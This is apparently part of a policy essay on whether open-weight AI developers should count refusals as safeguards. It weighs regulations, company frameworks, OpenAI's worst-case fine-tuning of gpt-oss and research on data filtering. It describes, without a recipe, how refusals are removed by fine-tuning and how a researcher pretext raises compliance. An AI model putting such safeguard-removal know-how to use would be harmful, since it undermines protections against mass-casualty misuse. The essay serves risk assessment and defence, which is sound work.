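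The code also lets a regulator see some of the developer's reasoning. Signatories prepare a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, and must update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting a risk. The appearance of an altered copy of the model might well undermine a justification based on refusals.

European rules may also put some responsibility on the person who makes the altered copy. Under the EU guidance that Tse and colleagues cite, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a dangerous model could arguably qualify. This would matter much more to an identifiable company than to an anonymous uploader. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when people modify open models for harmful purposes.

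Chinese official advice relies more on informing users. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls on model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, explain the security responsibilities that come with downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the advice does not cover how much credit a developer may give a safeguard that users can remove.

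The table sorts these documents by how much credit they imply refusals should get when a developer openly releases the weights of a model that would be too dangerous without refusals. Most entries are inferences, because few of the documents address this directly.

| Document | Most relevant provision | Credit implied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's example framework | No open weights at its chemical and biological risk level | None for those risks | Example text |
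| Tse and colleagues | Full release only if altered copies are acceptable too | None for full release, unclear for staged release | Voluntary guidance |
| Magic's policy | Safeguards depend on possession of the weights | None, by implication | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Robustness to attacks such as fine-tuning | None, on the natural reading | Voluntary code supporting a binding law |
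| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Tests without refusals, and with fine-tuning before a release of weights | Little, by implication | Company policy |
| Frontier Model Forum | Estimates of effort and of adversaries' persistence | Partial, in principle | Industry advice |
| Google DeepMind | Benefits of open release may outweigh risks | Left to judgement | Company policy |
| NVIDIA's framework | Limits on fine-tuning in its own tool | Not addressed | Company policy |
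| xAI's framework | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Full, if applied to open weights | Company policy |

### When a company has to follow its own framework

California has changed the legal status of the company policies in this table. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Center for AI Policy complained in 2025 that US law did not make Meta follow its own framework, but that was before the state passed the bill.

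The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model. The provisions that METR quotes do not require those mitigations to survive retraining, and they require developers to secure only "unreleased" weights. A developer could therefore count an open model's refusals fully as mitigations and still comply, as long as its framework allowed this.

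The duty to comply matters more when a developer has made a definite promise. If its framework gave refusals no credit in open releases, and it then relied on them to publish a "high" model, it would be breaking the law as well as its own policy. According to the website TensorFeed, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, but a finding that one of them had broken its safety commitments could harm it more in other ways.

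This arrangement may also discourage specific promises. Meta's commitment to "consider" adversaries who retrain a model is easy to keep and hard to enforce. If a company instead promised to repeat every refusal test after retraining, the attorney general could check whether it had done so. Until lawmakers specify what a framework must contain on this point, the most careful developers face the greatest legal risk.

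The law does improve on Meta's promise to publish its reports "in a timely manner". A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

OpenAI's promise to fine-tune a model before releasing its weights comes from its *Preparedness Framework*. The company's official framework under the Californian law is a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its framework under the European code. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. The promise presumably binds OpenAI in California only to the extent that the company has carried it over into the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

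## The arguments for full, partial and no credit

Few frameworks specify how much an open model's refusals should count, so each position has to be judged on its arguments. Much of the disagreement is about whether a risk rating should describe the behaviour of everyone who uses the model or only that of the few people who would go to some trouble to cause a catastrophe.

### Full credit: judging the model as released

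Developers rarely argue openly for full credit, but some of their rules imply it. xAI's pass mark would imply full credit if the company applied it to open-weight models, and Meta's would too if testers tried only jailbreaks.

The case for credit starts with the fact that most users run a model as they find it, so a model that refuses dangerous requests by default refuses them for nearly everyone. Some developers achieve this much better than others. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, reports a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. The article argues that any sufficiently capable model will have dangerous knowledge, so it is fairest to judge a model by how readily it shares that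 knowledge.

Many people also use open models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own servers. A host that leaves a model unaltered passes its refusals on to every customer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that these companies know which models they are running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. With refusals intact and some monitoring in place, an open model is much like a closed one for these customers.

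However, users can choose their host. *Guardrails Under Test* describes how someone could host a powerful model without refusals in a permissive country and offer it online to anyone with an account. Customers would need no technical skill. Police might find such a service easier to trace than a private copy, but a developer cannot know before release which hosts will appear.

Full credit also fits how people ordinarily judge products, where a manufacturer is responsible for what it sells and anyone who tampers with it is responsible for the result. Meta (2024) made a similar argument in comments to the US government, saying it wanted officials to focus on the responsible deployment of all models rather than on whether developers release the weights. It cited the safety measures built into Llama 2 and the harmful uses its licence prohibits.

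Responsibility for open models is less clear than this comparison suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility between developers and users. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the EU's revised product liability rules can apply to businesses that deploy modified models. But he thinks the EU's AI rules don't cover the most dangerous modifications, because removing refusals takes too little computing power to count as a significant change.

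Even a clear liability rule would not justify full credit. Courts decide who should pay for a harm, but a developer applying its safety framework has to estimate how likely the harm is, and that likelihood doesn't depend on who is to blame. If a developer can foresee that people will alter its model, its estimate should account for what they might do.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Meta could avoid ever having to stop development under its 2025 rules by defining the "proposed deployment context" narrowly. Judging an open model only as released is similarly narrow, because it leaves out most of the ways people can use the weights.

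### Partial credit: people who give up

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) nearly makes the case for partial credit. It finds that safeguards in open models can help resist some forms of misuse, but that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse them. A developer could therefore count refusals as a mitigation of misuse by people who lack that skill or are not motivated enough to use it.

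Even an easily bypassed refusal can stop someone whose motive is weak. A person who asks for something dangerous on impulse may drop the idea after a refusal and never learn that copies altered to remove refusals exist. Anyone who does learn of them still has to find one and get it running, and some will give up.

However, refusals do not stop every casual misuser. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same technical content. An unskilled person can therefore more than double their chance of getting an answer by giving a better excuse. The testers asked each question only once, so persistent users would probably do better. The results include closed models, so the weakness is not specific to open weights.

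Refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can damage its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. A chatbot that a business has adapted may therefore refuse less often than the original model did in its developer's tests.

The main objection to partial credit is that casual misuse seldom leads to the outcomes that safety frameworks cover. Someone who abandons a plan after one refusal was probably not close to making a biological weapon. A counterargument is that some dangerous people begin as casual enquirers. *Guardrails Under Test* makes this point about people who radicalise themselves online, for whom small amounts of help and encouragement can add up over a long conversation. An early refusal might interrupt that process, but to claim credit for this, a developer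 would need evidence that these people stop rather than switch to another model.

### No credit: the determined actor

Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open models, states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open release. Casper and colleagues seem to agree. Their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open models excludes any that users can trivially disable, and they leave ordinary safety fine-tuning off it.

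The argument is that finding a model that does not refuse adds little to the work of making and releasing a biological agent. That work includes obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory, getting through failed attempts and avoiding attention, perhaps for months. Someone prepared to do all this will also look for a model that does not refuse, so refusals mostly stop people who would have given up anyway.

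One objection is that determined people are often incompetent, and each extra step gives them another chance to fail. This objection has some force for hosted models, where a clumsy attempt to get past the refusals may also alert the company. But someone running an open model on a private machine can keep trying unobserved, and using a copy with the refusals removed takes no more skill than using the original. *Guardrails Under Test* adds that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that an open model without refusals fits this description well.

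The same article notes that removing refusals can also make a model less capable. If so, refusals would offer some protection even against determined actors. A no-credit rule can allow for this, since testers can remove the refusals and then rate the model on how well it performs. The developer should still leave a safety margin, because other people may manage to remove the refusals with less loss of capability.

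Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models also take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. That should reduce the number of attackers, but it offers little reassurance in scenarios where the attacker is a well-resourced group. It also stops protecting against everyone else once such a group releases its altered model online.

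Giving refusals no credit would only rule out open-weight releases of models that are too dangerous without refusals, though some might object that it would amount to banning open weights. For example, Thinking Machines released its Inkling models while treating their refusals as removable.

### What refusals do to expected harm

A simple calculation helps to show why these positions can seem so far apart. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and does not estimate the risk of any real model. Suppose *H* is the harm that a group would be expected to cause if the model had no refusals, and *c* is the share of that harm that the refusals prevent. The expected harm from all groups is then:

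**Expected harm = sum over all groups of *H* × (1 − *c*)**

The value of *c* can differ greatly from the share of requests that the model refuses. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests but nearly everyone it turns away gets the same help from an altered copy, *c* is close to zero.

Suppose that without refusals, casual misuse and determined actors would each cause 1,000 units of harm, and that refusals prevent 80% of the harm from casual misuse and 5% of the harm from determined actors.

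| Group | Harm without refusals | *c* | Harm with refusals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 1,000 | 0.8 | 200 | 80% |
| Determined actors | 1,000 | 0.05 | 950 | 5% |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,150 | 42.5% |

Someone concerned with all misuse could fairly say that refusals prevent over two-fifths of the harm. But if catastrophes come only from determined actors, refusals reduce the risk of catastrophe by just 5%. A framework limited to catastrophes should use the 5% figure.

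The percentage reduction in total harm can increase while the catastrophic risk stays the same. If casual misuse would cause 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, refusals reduce total harm by about 73%, but determined actors still cause 950 units. A developer that used the total reduction to rate catastrophic risk would give its model a better rating because more people wanted to misuse it in minor ways.

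The division between the two groups is too simple, though, because some catastrophic scenarios, including some of Meta's, involve people with little skill. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Novices may be less able to alter a model and less likely to know where to find an altered copy.

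Suppose that low-skill people cause 300 of the 1,000 units of harm from determined actors, and that refusals prevent 40% of this harm but still only 5% of the remaining 700 units. Harm from determined actors then falls to 845 units, a reduction of 15.5%. That is about three times the earlier figure, but it might not be enough to change a risk rating.

Low-skill actors may also account for more of the danger as models improve, because a sufficiently good model can supply the expertise they lack. This raises *H* for this group in particular, so it matters a great deal whether their *c* stays at 0.4.

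### How credit falls after release

Trained refusals probably won't keep stopping low-skill actors, because they can use someone else's altered copy of the model once one is easy to find. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but became far more accessible and popular in the months before May 2026.

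The next table continues the illustration on the assumption that, once altered copies are easy to find, refusals prevent 50% of casual misuse and 10% of the harm from low-skill determined actors.

| Group | Harm without refusals | *c* at release | Harm at release | *c* later | Harm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 1,000 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Low-skill determined actors | 300 | 0.4 | 180 | 0.1 | 270 |
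| Skilled determined actors | 700 | 0.05 | 665 | 0.05 | 665 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 1,045 | | 1,435 |

Refusals now reduce the harm from determined actors by only 6.5%. They hinder casual misusers more, since many will never look for a copy of the model with the refusals removed.

A rating made on release day can therefore be accurate at the time but misleading about the model's lifetime. Suppose people use the model for two years, and *c* for low-skill determined actors is 0.4 in the first month and 0.1 in the other 23. If the potential harm is the same each month, the average *c* is about 0.11.

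Temporary protection could still be valuable if it gave defenders time to prepare. Software makers, for example, could use a few months to fix flaws that a new model can find. But a developer can obtain that time more reliably by hosting the model before publishing its weights, as Thinking Machines recommends. The developer then decides how long the period lasts, whereas refusals in published weights offer protection only until someone removes the refusals.

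### If a model without refusals already exists

Some developers justify open releases by arguing that the models add little to what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing this marginal risk. Analysts describe the threat and the likely attackers, then assess the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. Next they look for evidence of what open models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined did not complete these steps.

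When they applied the method, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgement about software dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Mythos Preview is not an open model, but it shows how quickly the relevant abilities can change.

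Suppose an equally capable model without refusals is already circulating. Refusals in a new model then prevent little harm, because anyone refused can use the existing one. For the same reason, releasing the new model adds little risk. If determined actors could already cause 950 of the 1,000 units of harm, the new model adds 50, and refusals with a *c* of 0.05 prevent 2.5 of those. The developer may reasonably decide that 50 units is acceptable, but the refusals barely affect that decision.

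Thinking Machines reasoned this way about Inkling, testing versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility would make dangerous abilities easier to use. This was sensible because two models with the same test scores may not be equally useful to an amateur.

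The argument does not help with the first open model to have a particular dangerous ability. Because no other open model could substitute for it, its refusals would matter most, but people would also have the strongest reason to remove them.

Judging models by marginal risk can also let one company use another's mistake to justify a release. If a company gives its refusals too much credit and publishes a dangerous model, and someone then removes the refusals, a competitor can use the altered copy as its baseline and truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk. Bengio and colleagues describe how many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, and here those increases would start from a baseline that is already too high.

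A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this, but it may block releases that would make little practical difference. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

### Do hosted models have the same weakness?

Some companies let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's own servers. Researchers have used these services to remove refusals from closed models, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying vulnerability. One could use this to argue for full credit. If developers count refusals on hosted models that customers can fine-tune, they should arguably count them on open models too.

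A company has more ways to limit misuse when it hosts fine-tuning than when it releases the weights. *Public Safety*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA's work on open weights, says that a host can screen the data customers submit for fine-tuning and add examples that reinforce safety. These measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. Thinking Machines, which runs the hosted fine-tuning service Tinker, accepts that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary access does, but notes that the provider keeps its other controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recognises that refusals can be removed from hosted models too, but finds that removing them is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

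Treating open models and hosted models that customers can fine-tune consistently would mean giving refusals less credit on the hosted models, rather than more on the open ones. Hosted models can earn a lower risk rating through their other safeguards, such as the "multi-layered mitigations" in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). A company that let anonymous customers fine-tune a model without monitoring would have a much weaker case for a lower rating, although it could still shut the service down.

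In its 2024 comments, Meta also warned that closed models create an "illusion of security", since someone could steal or leak the weights. Developers should therefore include the chance of theft when they rate hosted models. But that risk doesn't make an open model's refusals any more durable, and attackers can download an open model's weights without stealing them.

### The costs of too much credit and too little

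If a developer gives refusals too much credit, it may publish a model that it should have withheld, and it cannot undo the mistake. The developer may also give regulators and the public a false sense of security. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, an article from late 2024, calls Meta's safeguards "theatre". It reports that Meta's researchers found that Llama 3 sometimes complied with clearly malicious requests, but expected deployers to add guardrails. Criminals would have no reason to do so, though honest businesses might.

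Tests can add to this false confidence. According to Tse and colleagues, the usual methods for evaluating durable safeguards can make them look stronger than they are. They also cite evidence that the larger a model is, the more dangerous ability it gains when its safeguards are removed. If that continues, overestimating refusals will become more dangerous.

Too much credit also weakens the incentive to develop better protection. Filtering training data and making models resistant to tampering take money and effort, and a developer has less reason to do either if ordinary refusals earn it the same risk rating. *Guardrails Under Test* finds that no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to build refusals that people cannot remove without destroying the model's abilities, and that hardly anyone seems to be funding this work on a large scale.

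Giving refusals no credit also has a drawback, because developers would earn no better rating for training models to behave well by default, and some might then do less of it. In the first version of the illustration, leaving out refusals would add 800 units of harm from casual misuse but only 50 from determined actors. A rule that counted only catastrophes would leave out most of this added harm, even though the public would certainly notice it.

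Even without credit, developers have reasons to train refusals, such as protecting their reputation and satisfying business customers. A framework could also require refusals without crediting them. Every open model would have to meet a standard for default behaviour before release, but meeting it would not lower the model's catastrophic risk rating. This would preserve most of the benefit of refusals for casual users without treating them as protection against determined actors.

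Unnecessarily withholding a model delays research and useful products, but the developer can still release it later. That favours giving refusals too little credit over too much when the possible harm is catastrophic. The argument is weaker for less dangerous models, where a delay might do more harm than the misuse it prevents.

### Possible rules for giving credit

Developers could decide on credit separately for each threat scenario, as Meta's 2026 framework allows. They would estimate how much harm refusals prevent in each scenario and publish their evidence. This makes sense because refusal rates vary by subject, which a single score would hide. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations.

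Under this rule, a developer could earn more credit by describing the attacker as less capable. To prevent this, the rule could require developers to assume that every attacker can get an altered copy of the model unless they have good evidence to the contrary. Developers would then earn little credit in most catastrophic scenarios.

Credit could also expire after a fixed period or when a working altered copy appears. Meta already promises to update its preparedness reports after events such as a major incident, and says it may re-evaluate mitigations periodically. But a worse rating would not remove existing copies of an open model from circulation.

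Expiring credit would therefore work only if the developer could show in advance that the risk would be acceptable without refusals once the credit ran out. It might reasonably expect software makers to fix a known set of flaws within three months, but it would be much harder to promise that defences against a new biological threat would be ready by a certain date.

A simpler rule would let developers count refusals when they assess harms below the catastrophic level, such as fraud, harassment or smaller acts of violence, but not when they assess mass-casualty attacks. The smaller harms can still be serious. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths in total. Few if any of these could have passed the 50-death mark in California's law on their own, so a framework built around catastrophes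 would largely overlook them.

This rule would reward useful default behaviour without letting it justify the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw, especially for cyberattacks, where the same tool might disrupt one company or thousands. In doubtful cases, a developer could choose not to count refusals.

Finally, developers could receive credit according to how well a safeguard resists removal by people who have the weights. Testers would try to remove it with a stated amount of time, skill and computing power, and the developer would receive credit only if they failed. This fits the proposal from Özcan and colleagues to make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Ordinary refusals would receive almost no credit, but developers would benefit from finding safeguards that are harder to remove. The test would have to be considerably harder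 than the attacks people can manage at release, because attack methods will improve while the published weights stay the same.

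## Experiments that test open models without their refusals

A developer can avoid having to decide whether refusals count as a mitigation by using worst-case testing to measure how dangerous its model is without them. If the result is below the developer's limit, the developer can publish the weights. If it is above the limit, the developer needs a different safeguard that outsiders cannot easily undo.

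### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that this tests the wrong model, because determined attackers will alter the released one. The team, all at OpenAI, therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released it in August 2025.

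For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises that involve finding a hidden piece of text. They left out the third risk in OpenAI's framework, AI that improves itself, because gpt-oss was not close to the "High" level for that risk and they doubted that more training would change this.

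Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build a similar model from scratch. They also tested a version that no longer refused requests but had no special training in biology or hacking. This helped them distinguish between gains from compliance and gains in ability.

They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". For the biology comparison, they used a version of o3 without refusals and added three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the specially trained gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

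| Test | Experts' score | Trained gpt-oss compared with experts | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Lower | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower |
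| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The long-answer test shows that refusals can hide a model's ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the trained version did better than the human experts. The other three tests mostly use harmless questions about laboratory work, which the released model rarely refused, so its scores on them were already a fair measure of its ability.

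SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. OpenAI reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, still found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

The special training barely helped in cybersecurity. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores.

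Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but someone attacking a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

### How the scores supported release

OpenAI concluded from these tests that gpt-oss stayed below the "High" level even after special training. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the weights would add little to the biological abilities already available in open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given the existing models the same special training, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities, which strengthens the second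 conclusion.

Neither conclusion depends on refusals. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse, but it could have made the same case for a model that answered everything.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring because o3 was itself near the limit. METR (2025) notes in its review of the study that o3 had beaten the expert baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and missed only the one on published protocols. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The case that gpt-oss was safe enough to release therefore relied heavily on the model's weakness at spotting mistakes in laboratory work.

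Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they cannot tell how far below a "High" rating either model was. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for that rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them.

The outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations for the study. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that they marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting and reported failures caused by refusals separately from those caused by lack of ability. METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled, but not the sixth, which asked for clear criteria.

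The reviewers worked within narrow limits, though. OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI before publishing it. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, although METR says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

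OpenAI also excluded what several groups could achieve by building on each other's published work, which matters a great deal for open models. For example, a biology start-up might spend heavily on retraining gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the improved version, which people with far fewer resources could then adapt. METR mentions this scenario as an example of what its review did not cover. A worst-case test that considers only what one attacker could do alone will miss this risk.

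### The limits of a worst-case test

A worst-case test shows what a particular team achieved with the data, tools and time it had. Another team might do better, so the result is a minimum rather than the true worst case, and developers have to judge how much to add to it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly limited, that they used simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out.

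The test can also overstate the danger from less capable people. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, and assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have. If the model is still well below the limit after this training, a developer can be fairly confident that a novice working alone won't push it past the limit. The developer can be less confident about a well-funded laboratory, or about a novice who downloads that laboratory's modified model.

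A worst-case test also doesn't measure how many people would go to this trouble. It shows what the model could do for a group, which helps to estimate *H* in the earlier calculation of expected harm, the harm that group would cause if the model had no refusals. But *H* also depends on how many people want to cause harm and would carry out their plans. Wallace and colleagues warn that their scores don't account for how easy a model is to run or how often it makes mistakes.

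Test results also go out of date. By August 2026, SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, had found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading hosted models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and sensitive biology. If OpenAI repeated its comparison with open models today, gpt-oss would probably look much less significant. But people who retrain gpt-oss now can use better tools and newer models, so OpenAI's 2025 results may understate what they can get it to do.

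Thinking Machines used a simpler form of the method for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, which it released in July 2026. The versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new uplift on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cybersecurity tasks. Four outside organisations also tested the models, including FAR.AI, which tested them on weapons and hacking.

Unlike OpenAI, Thinking Machines does not describe training these versions to be better at dangerous tasks. Its test therefore measures what the models can do once someone removes the refusals, but not what a skilled group could add through such training. Thinking Machines also relied mainly on comparison with other open models, whereas OpenAI used a fixed limit as well. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its method will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

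Wallace and colleagues think even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. A worst-case test would then rule out publishing them, however good their refusals were, unless developers had found a safeguard that survives retraining.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could provide such a safeguard. Researchers from the open research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data with most of the text relevant to biological weapons removed. Because the models were otherwise alike, any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

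The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary, then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in the final one.

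O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of them right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

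The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The two approaches worked about equally well before any tampering. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand.

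Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the team trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology. A business that adapts an open model could therefore accidentally disable circuit breaking, just as it can accidentally weaken refusals.

Filtering did not help, however, when someone supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, and the two methods generally worked best together, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplying the information.

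How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker lacks. The model may add little if the attacker could easily find the information without it. A more capable model could add much more by explaining a difficult paper or combining several sources. The models in this study were too weak to show how large that effect might be.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing general tendencies. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes less resistant to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, from many kinds of text, whereas precise scientific facts come from relatively few documents. If so, filtering could protect against some biological threats, but developers might still need refusals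 for other risks.

The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the false texts still made the models more familiar with the subject.

### What would earn a safeguard credit

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough to justify a lower risk rating. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect. Gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Casper and colleagues think the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* may come from differences between the filters, but developers often don't publish enough information to check.

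Better evidence would resemble O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. They compared filtered models with an unfiltered one, tried to undo the protection in several ways, reported how much retraining it withstood, and released the models so that others could try to undo it too. A developer seeking credit under a safety framework would also have to show that the model it intends to publish stays below the risk limit after similar attempts to remove its protection.

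Worst-case testing can account for most of the effect of filtering automatically. If the filtering worked, the model will still score low after testers remove its refusals and retrain it, so the developer can give it a lower rating from the start. Refusals can't lower the rating this way because the testers have removed them.

Even so, the rating would depend on how much retraining the developer expects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone who can retrain a model briefly can run a few thousand more steps for little extra money. They think getting good data may be harder. The harmless dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material could be harder to collect. That might stop a small cell but would be a minor obstacle for a government.

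### Tamper resistance at the end of 2026

Research in 2026 has made filtering training data look more promising, although mostly in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tested removing individual words and phrases as well as removing whole documents. With words and phrases removed, their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. Both methods had a larger effect in larger models.

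Their results on retraining are more mixed. In the largest models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much data after word-level filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, it took only 1.5 times as much. Larger models also needed less retraining to recover, relative to their original training. Filtering may therefore leave a bigger gap in a larger model's knowledge that still takes comparatively little retraining to fill.

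Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with word-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as unfiltered ones, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Filtering therefore need not make refusals harder to teach, and a developer could use it to limit what determined actors can extract while still training refusals for casual misusers.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends this research to models that process protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with up to 3 billion weights worse at tasks involving those proteins, but not at other tasks. Larger models again tended to lose more performance on the viral protein tasks.

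Filtering may also work better in combination with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. At 1 billion weights, bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced what the model learned about other subjects, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

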